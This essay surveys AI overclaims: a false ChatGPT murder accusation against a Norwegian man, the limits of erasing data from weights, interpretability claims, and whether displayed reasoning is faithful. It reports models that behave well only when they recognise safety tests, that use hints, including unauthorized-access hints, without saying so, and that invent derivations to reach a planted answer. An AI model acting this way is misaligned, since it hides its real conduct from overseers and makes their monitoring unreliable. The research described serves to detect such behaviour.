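Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen of Norway who had never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy group filed for him with Norway's regulator on 20 March, points out that some other details were right. Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT had set the story, and the age gap it gave between two of the boys was close to the real one.

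Those details suggest that the model held information about Holmen, but they don't prove it. Suppose a model that invents a Norwegian crime story sets it in Trondheim one time in ten and gives the family three sons one time in ten. Both details would then be right by chance for one man like Holmen in a hundred:

1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

A great many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and those who receive a false answer with accurate personal details in it are the most likely to complain. The Hamburg paper's warning about coincidence is therefore sound here. A fair test would ask the chatbot the same question about many invented Norwegian names and count how often the same details appeared. The complaint doesn't report such a test.

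The complaint documents a single conversation, which can't show whether the model's weights favour this particular accusation. If the model made the same accusation in most of a thousand new conversations, its weights would favour that story, and there would be a stable error to correct. If it told a different story each time, the weights would contain a tendency to invent accusations but no particular one.

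Research on another company's model suggests how such inventions arise. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and that internal features for familiar names turn this default off. If the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person, it may answer anyway and make up the rest.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT since improved with online search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that the chatbot no longer called Holmen a murderer. Search adds current web pages to the model's input when it answers, which can prevent a false statement without removing its cause from the weights.

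### What "correct" and "delete" can mean for weights

noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. The first request is easy to carry out, because the answer is text in a saved conversation. The second could have a perverse effect. Teaching a model accurate facts about a private man would put more of his personal data into its weights. For him, the better correction would be a model that replies that it doesn't know who he is.

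| Measure | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the conversation | The saved answer | Anything in the weights |
| Blocking an output | What users see | Anything in the weights |
| Adding web search | The text the model works from | Anything in the weights |
| Fine-tuning or editing | Some of the weights | Information that other questions or methods can reach |
| Retraining without the person's data | All of the weights | The tendency to invent |

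Editing a model is the closest equivalent to deleting one entry, but it is unreliable. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used methods like Meng's to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rephrasing questions and reading the model's intermediate layers. They recovered a supposedly deleted fact up to 38% of the time when allowed a short list of guesses.

noyb goes too far in the other direction when it suggests that only retraining the entire model could make a person sure that such an output was gone. Retraining without a document removes what the model learned from that document. If the murder story was in no document, a newly trained model could invent it again, or something worse.

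OpenAI mostly handles correction and erasure requests by controlling what ChatGPT says. When noyb complained in April 2024 about a public figure's wrong date of birth, the company replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but not correct it, according to noyb. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a 2026 help page, describes an erasure request as a request to stop information "from appearing in ChatGPT responses" and doesn't mention changing the weights. Canadian regulators accepted a similar approach. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists a tool that blocks specific details about a public figure from outputs as an improvement to correction and deletion.

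A Dutch user's complaint shows how limited the right of access currently is. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) recounts that the user asked for all personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI answered that its training data is not indexed by person. It searched for the user's email address and found no instance of it, but said that searching for specific identifiers could not find everything about the user. It offered to filter the user's verified data out of future training runs, which would not change existing models. The regulator closed the case when the user did not reply.

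Blocking is a reasonable remedy for someone mainly concerned with what strangers read about them, and it may work better than deletion for a hallucination. It protects people only while the filter is in place and detects the question, and it gives no protection once somebody has a copy of the weights. On Hamburg's view, a person has no claim beyond the input and output, and the GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model. On the EDPB's view, the person may have such a claim if the false statement can be obtained from the model by reasonable means. Holmen's complaint could test that difference. The Irish regulator has taken it over from Norway's, and it was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb's case log.

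## Claims that the inner workings of models are now understood

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden that advocates of safety rules often called models a "black box" with hidden logic, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm made the same statement in evidence to the UK Parliament, and Martin Casado, one of its general partners, repeated it at a US Senate forum.

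The firm did not name the advancements. Its letter was about open-source AI, models that anyone may download and modify. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a blog post supporting the letter, presents the broad definitions in Biden's executive order on AI as a threat to such models. Andreessen Horowitz's submission to a House of Lords committee, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, praises open source for giving academics "an unbounded laboratory". A government that worries about opaque models has a reason to restrict who can download them, but that reason would be much weaker if researchers could see how models reach their conclusions.

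The letter's signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, recounts the reaction. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government. Both oppose the race to build more powerful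 AI, so they have a reason to publicize the episode, but the admissions came from people who had made or signed the claim.

The firm may have had a real result in mind. A month before the letter, Anthropic (2023) had reported breaking the internal activity of a small language model into patterns that people could read. The excitement spread well beyond specialists. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of the paper, told readers that nobody could look inside an AI, "Until now!" But the model had one layer of 512 neurons. Llama 2 70B, the largest model that Meta was then offering for download, had 80 layers of 28,672:

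80 × 28,672 ≈ 2.3 million neurons, or about 4,500 times as many

The statement is also unjustified on a narrower reading. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect all its numbers, but the firm claimed that the logic behind the model's conclusions was no longer hidden. That could be recognized as an overclaim when the firm made it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers at the AI companies were more careful. Their explanation of why models are hard to interpret became standard teaching in the field before some of them began to doubt it.

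A neuron in a language model is a unit that combines many inputs into one number, its activation. Researchers could interpret a model by labelling its neurons if each neuron stood for one concept, but some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic used this neuron as an example in 2023 when it concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding".

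The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and makes each neuron serve several unrelated concepts. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs three concepts. It can give each concept a pair of activations, spaced like three spokes of a wheel:

cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the two results. If only a cat is present, "cat" scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative scores gives the right answer. If a cat and a car are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each concept scores only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as concepts rarely occur together. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own.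 In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed that small artificial networks learn arrangements like this one.

If large models work the same way, researchers need to recover the spokes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the model's activations at some point, *x*, and turns them into a much longer list of features, *f*, most of them zero. From those features it then builds a reconstruction of the original activations, *x̂*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

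loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose the autoencoder can describe the same activations with three features of total strength 3 and an error of 0.2, or with twenty features of total strength 8 and an error of 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.5 and 0.85, so training favours the three-feature description. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.23 and 0.13, so training favours the twenty-feature description. The researchers choose λ, so the features depend on their choice as well as on the model.

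Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. People, or another AI model, add the labels afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A convincing label can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. As with memorization, careful researchers have to test their method on a case where there is nothing to find.

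### What Anthropic announced in May 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder it trained had 34 million features, including some that responded to landmarks, errors in code, flattery and deception. The company said it had identified how the model represents millions of concepts, and presented this as the first detailed look inside a modern commercial language model.

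The best-known demonstration of a model's internal features was a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because one feature had been amplified. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution told its audience that anyone who had played with the chatbot already had "an intuitive sense" of what such features can do. The demonstration was good evidence that the feature influenced the model's output, but much weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature at its normal strength.

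Anthropic listed the main gaps in the same announcement. The features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and finding the rest with the same method would take more computing power than training the model had. Knowing the features didn't reveal how the model used them, and the company had yet to show that the features could help make a model safer. According to its technical paper, Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The autoencoders also failed to account for up to 35% of the variation in the activations they were trained to reconstruct.

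Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticized the paper the day it appeared. He had published ten predictions about it in advance. He admired its experiments but thought it fell short of his expectations, and he was beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety did. His technical objection was that Anthropic hadn't shown that its features outperformed simpler methods at useful tasks.

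That complaint was fair, and Anthropic had conceded part of it. The accusation about motives is weaker. A company mainly interested in appearances would have had little reason to publish the figure for London boroughs, and Google DeepMind, a competitor, was investing heavily in the same technique. The full announcement is hard to call an overclaim, but its title, about mapping the mind of a language model, suggested a more complete understanding than the text supported.

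Investors gave less weight to the caveats. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, which promotes an interview with the chief executive of the interpretability startup Goodfire, advertises "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Goodfire itself soon published an essay arguing that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

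Casper's question about usefulness got an answer in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers set the probe's weights using examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe's output is only a score, which doesn't explain anything about the model. The team expected features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training examples.

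They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one asking only for synonyms of the words in an alarming text. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new material. A detector based on a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about twenty features fit them but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only half the gap.

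A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. But the features may instead have performed poorly because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the autoencoder was right not to find one, and the probe succeeded by combining many concepts. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was true. They decided to give research on autoencoders lower priority but stressed that they did not consider the technique useless. For example, it had helped them notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details of formatting.

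Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. Two of the five researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on the DeepMind tests, so the studies are not fully independent. But both had worked on autoencoders for years, and the results were unfavourable to that work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey with contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already listed many of the technique's flaws.

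By December 2025 Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and that near-complete explanations still felt "far out of reach". Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that, in Nanda's view, the most ambitious version of the project "is probably dead".

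### Cammarata's case for the neuron

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the cat-and-car neuron, argued that the field had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at Goodfire, he blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on the network's design and on weak research tools. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none in the original. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

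Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to the field, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and other researchers had assumed that later neurons reassembled the car from those pieces, but he now says that none do. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

For language models, he proposes that neurons with several functions usually started with one and gradually added related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the end result. Based on a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative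 activations separately. An OpenAI project he had started found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, but its title includes none of these caveats. Some readers declared the essay the most important AI paper of the year, and Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

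*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, provided more detailed evidence in November. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

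Researchers outside Goodfire reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel author John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though its inputs alone would suggest that it mixes unrelated concepts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

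| Figure | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.7% | Neurons that the OpenAI project could interpret in 2023 | Cammarata |
| roughly 90% | Neurons with one main job in Qwen3-32B, counting each sign separately | Cammarata |
| about 1% or less | Sampled cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | Shone and Dunlap |
| under 0.01% | The inner workings of the best models that anyone understands | Hilton |

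The 90% and the 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can know nearly every word in a contract and still not know what it obliges anyone to do. Hilton's number depends on what would count as understanding a model, so it is best read as "almost nothing". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly put progress at less than one-thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue, and say they did not calculate that figure.

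### Whether superposition was an overclaim

Researchers taught superposition widely for several years, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders assumed it. If Cammarata is right, they taught something false about the models they had studied most. Even then, it was an overclaim only if it went beyond what the evidence supported at the time.

There was a good deal of evidence. Small networks learned superposition when researchers gave them too few neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers tried to interpret the neurons of their one-layer language model. The typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about its purpose. Anthropic also chose its words with some care, writing that polysemantic neurons respond to "seemingly unrelated inputs", which is still true of the neuron for John.

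The weak point was the example from InceptionV1, a single circuit whose interpretation nobody had confirmed. It became standard evidence about neural networks in general. Popular accounts then dropped what caution there was. Astral Codex Ten, for example, explained the theory under the heading "Inside Every AI Is A Bigger AI, Trying To Get Out", which presents a hypothesis as a fact.

Even so, this was mostly ordinary scientific revision. Cammarata publicly corrected his own work and explained his mistake. The mistake also made models look harder to understand than they were, so it did not give regulators false reassurance. The correction may also need revision. Google DeepMind still listed superposition among the obstacles to reverse-engineering in December 2025, and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, benefits if people believe that models are interpretable.

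### When "black box" is the overclaim

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that companies exaggerate how mysterious their systems are because they can't be held responsible for what nobody can explain. This argument predates chatbots. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by a system's complexity from opacity caused by corporate secrecy or the public's lack of technical training. In 2018 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll called inscrutability a fallacy. He argued that people can always examine what a system is for, what went into it and what comes out, and that whoever deploys it has decided it is fit for some use.

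The complaint has merit. A company knows which data it collected, what behaviour it rewarded in training, which tests it ran and what it decided to release, all without reading the weights. It can also measure much of what a model does. For example, OpenAI could count regurgitated articles in millions of conversations without explaining any of the model's neurons. A company may well be right that it can't explain why a model produced a particular sentence. But calling the model a "black box" is an overclaim when the term covers the company's own decisions, or facts it could establish by testing. OpenAI's argument in Munich that nobody could locate a lyric in the weights came close to this, because the chatbot's answers had already shown that the lyrics were recoverable.

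But Kroll's argument does not remove the technical problem. Records of inputs and outputs can't show what a model will do in an untested situation, which is what safety researchers most want to know. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the heads of leading companies acknowledging that the field does not understand current models: Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025.

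Those acknowledgements are hard to reconcile with the same companies' statements to regulators about what their models store. If OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand its models, it can't consistently give an unqualified assurance about everything the weights hold, though it can still say that it has looked for memorized text and found little.

### What researchers can explain at the end of 2026

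Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a particular mistake. In one case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the research lab Transluce asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and the model answered 9.11. The lab had collected statistics on what activated each neuron and had trained another model to summarize them in English. Some of the most active neurons were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Researchers have also traced several single computations, such as simple sums, from input to output.

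Partial understanding can be enough to correct a false reassurance. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic established that the model had become better at recognizing the tests and behaved well during them. The team compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction, *v*, that tracked whether it treated a situation as a test, and then subtracted that direction as the model ran:

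new activations = x − α × v

α sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases. A company that had looked only at the model's outputs could have sincerely announced that the problem was gone. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the single pair of prompts.

Neurons are proving useful for similar work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text, steer models and help an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. As detectors, the neurons beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

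Nobody can yet give a complete account of how a large model produces even one token, and scale is a large part of the difficulty. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied to Goodfire by measuring how many neurons 23 open-weight models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons and the largest has 62 layers of 21,504, so the number of neurons rose about twentyfold:

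37.9% × 36,864 ≈ 14,000 neurons per token
21.5% × 1,333,248 ≈ 287,000 neurons per token

A person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to read the descriptions for a single token, and would still have to work out how the neurons combine. AI agents can read faster, as Goodfire's did, but someone then has to check their work.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the models that most people use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of Goodfire's methods to carry over to the companies' own models, but notes that outsiders can't tell because the designs are secret.

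On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, announced a change of priorities much like Google DeepMind's a year earlier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. The team needs to investigate past misbehaviour and catch problems that don't show up in what a model writes.

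## Whether the reasoning a model displays is how it reached its answer

Since late 2024, AI companies have offered "reasoning models", which write out their working at length, in words anyone can read, before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Companies have often presented the chain of thought to customers as a view of that process, sometimes with a warning that it might not be one.

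### What the companies told their users

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the chain of thought as a safety advance because it "enables us to observe the model thinking in a legible way". A later passage was more careful, suggesting that the company could "read the mind" of the model, assuming its chain of thought "is faithful and legible".

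Two months later DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, advertised a transparent "thought process in real-time". The claim is easy to defend if "transparent" means only that users could read the text as the model wrote it. OpenAI, by contrast, was showing its users a summary of its model's reasoning.

Google made the strongest claim when it brought a reasoning model to its Gemini app in early 2025. Its announcement, *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*, told users that they could "see why it responded in a certain way" and "trace the model's line of reasoning", and included no caveat.

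Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and let users read its raw chain of thought. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) listed trust as a benefit, because people could check answers more easily, but warned that nobody knew for certain whether the text "truly represents what's going on in the model's mind". The company's own results suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss". Anthropic concluded that it could not base strong safety arguments on reading the text.

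OpenAI expanded the reasoning display of another model, o3-mini, the same month. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said that understanding how the model reasons "helps build trust in its answers". Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that a spokesperson promised users "more clarity and confidence in its responses". Neither article quotes a warning about faithfulness.

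Some later descriptions use the word "internal". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the chain of thought "a model's internal reasoning", and Google's *Gemini thinking*, a page for developers, offers "insights into the model's internal reasoning process". The word is accurate if it means text that the company normally keeps from users, but a reader could easily take it to mean the computation inside the network.

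Researchers had published good reasons for doubt before any of these launches. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter for a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the written explanations never mentioned the pattern.

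Google's sentence was therefore an overclaim when the company published it. Users could see what the model had written, but they could not learn from the text alone why the model had responded as it did. OpenAI's phrase about observing the model thinking would also have been an overclaim if the post had not then stated its assumption. Anthropic's post is the most accurate of the group, although a customer who read only the paragraph on trust would have missed the warning.

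Academic researchers often make the same assumption as Google. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, the latest from June 2025. It counted 217 whose main claims relied on the chain of thought as an account of how a model works. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The counts are approximate because GPT-4o worked from excerpts.

### The hint experiment

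The usual test of faithfulness gives a model a hint and checks whether its reasoning mentions it. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

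faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changes a model's answer on 40 questions out of 100, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no effect on those answers and the reasoning didn't need to mention it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, or a made-up data field that contained one. Others were more troubling. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use the information.

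Averaged over all types of hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The team then tried to raise the rate by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, where it would have more use for its written reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic illustrates this with a question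 about what increases the risk of cancer. The hint points to fish, which is wrong, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

These situations were artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. Real users seldom include an answer key in their questions, and the researchers tested only two companies' models.

### Why the rates differ so much

In *Lie to Me* (March 2026), Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that he could score, and their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

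| Model | Study | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (Young's lowest) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (Young's highest) | Young | 89.9% |

The two results for R1 differ by 36 percentage points. Young attributes the gap to his blunter hints, possible changes to the hosted version of R1, and scoring that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The scoring method alone can change the result substantially. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases by searching for key phrases and sending unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Anyone who quotes either 25% or 75% as a fixed property of a model is overclaiming.

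The type of hint also affected how often models mentioned it in their reasoning, but model size made little difference. Models mentioned the hint only 35.5% of the time when it was a statement that they had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% of the time when it was an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorization.

The test can also count an omission when the hint's content had no influence on the answer. Any addition to a prompt can change a model's answer, so some switches to the hinted option would have happened regardless of the hint's content. If 30 answers in 100 switch and 3 of them would have switched anyway, leaving the hint out of the reasoning in those 3 cases is accurate.

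*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint favours option B, and the model therefore examines B more closely, writes an argument for it and picks B because of that argument. The text leaves out why the model focused on B but gives the argument that settled the answer. This describes some cases fairly, but it fits Anthropic's reward experiment badly, because the chains of thought there often switched abruptly from the right answer to the hinted one without giving a reason.

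### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments infer a model's hidden process from its outward behavior. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) aimed to trace the computation itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59.

The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the total is somewhere in the nineties. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5, and only 95 fits both results. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. That is the method children learn at school, where they add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

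Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the method it used. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. On this account, the model gave the explanation that people usually give and was not being deceptive.

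The example shows that a model's description of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought because the model described its method after answering. If the model had written out the carrying first, those digits could have helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues nevertheless use the example as evidence about chains of thought.

In another example from the same research, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers gave it a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8 and the result was 4. The tracing indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value leads to 4. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the internal activity did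 include the step that the model had written down. The written reasoning looked similar in both cases, although it was invented in the first and faithful in the second.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce distortions of its own.

### When the model needs the text

The best defence of displayed reasoning is that models often need it to reach their answers. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many successive steps it can perform. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from it. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose steadily with the number of tokens it could use for reasoning.

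In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues applied this to safety. They argued that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, those steps have to appear in the text, where someone can read them, and they supported this with experiments on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the work on eleven models from several companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

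They compared two kinds of hint, both pointing to a wrong answer. The simple kind stated the answer in a data field. The complex kind made the model work it out, for example from the instruction to compute (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on, and "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4:

X + D = 23 + 3 = 26, and 26 ÷ 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C

All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and their reasoning often didn't mention the hints. The gap was largest for GPT-5.5, whose rate of giving the planted answer without mentioning the hint was 38 percentage points higher than its rate of choosing that answer when there was no hint. With complex hints, the gap fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and to about zero for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always wrote out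 the calculation.

This result helps reconcile the argument from necessity with Anthropic's finding that reasoning tended to be less faithful on harder questions. A simple hint takes no effort to use, however hard the question is, and it saves more work on a hard one. The model has to write something down only when the hint itself is hard to use.

Models differ in what they can work out without writing. Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that required multiplying large numbers, such as 4,657 × 3,286, and taking the remainder after division by 4. Most models needed to write this out, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points in accuracy from doing so. It may have used a shortcut, since the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Either way, a company can't assume that the next model will need to show its working on a task just because an earlier one did.

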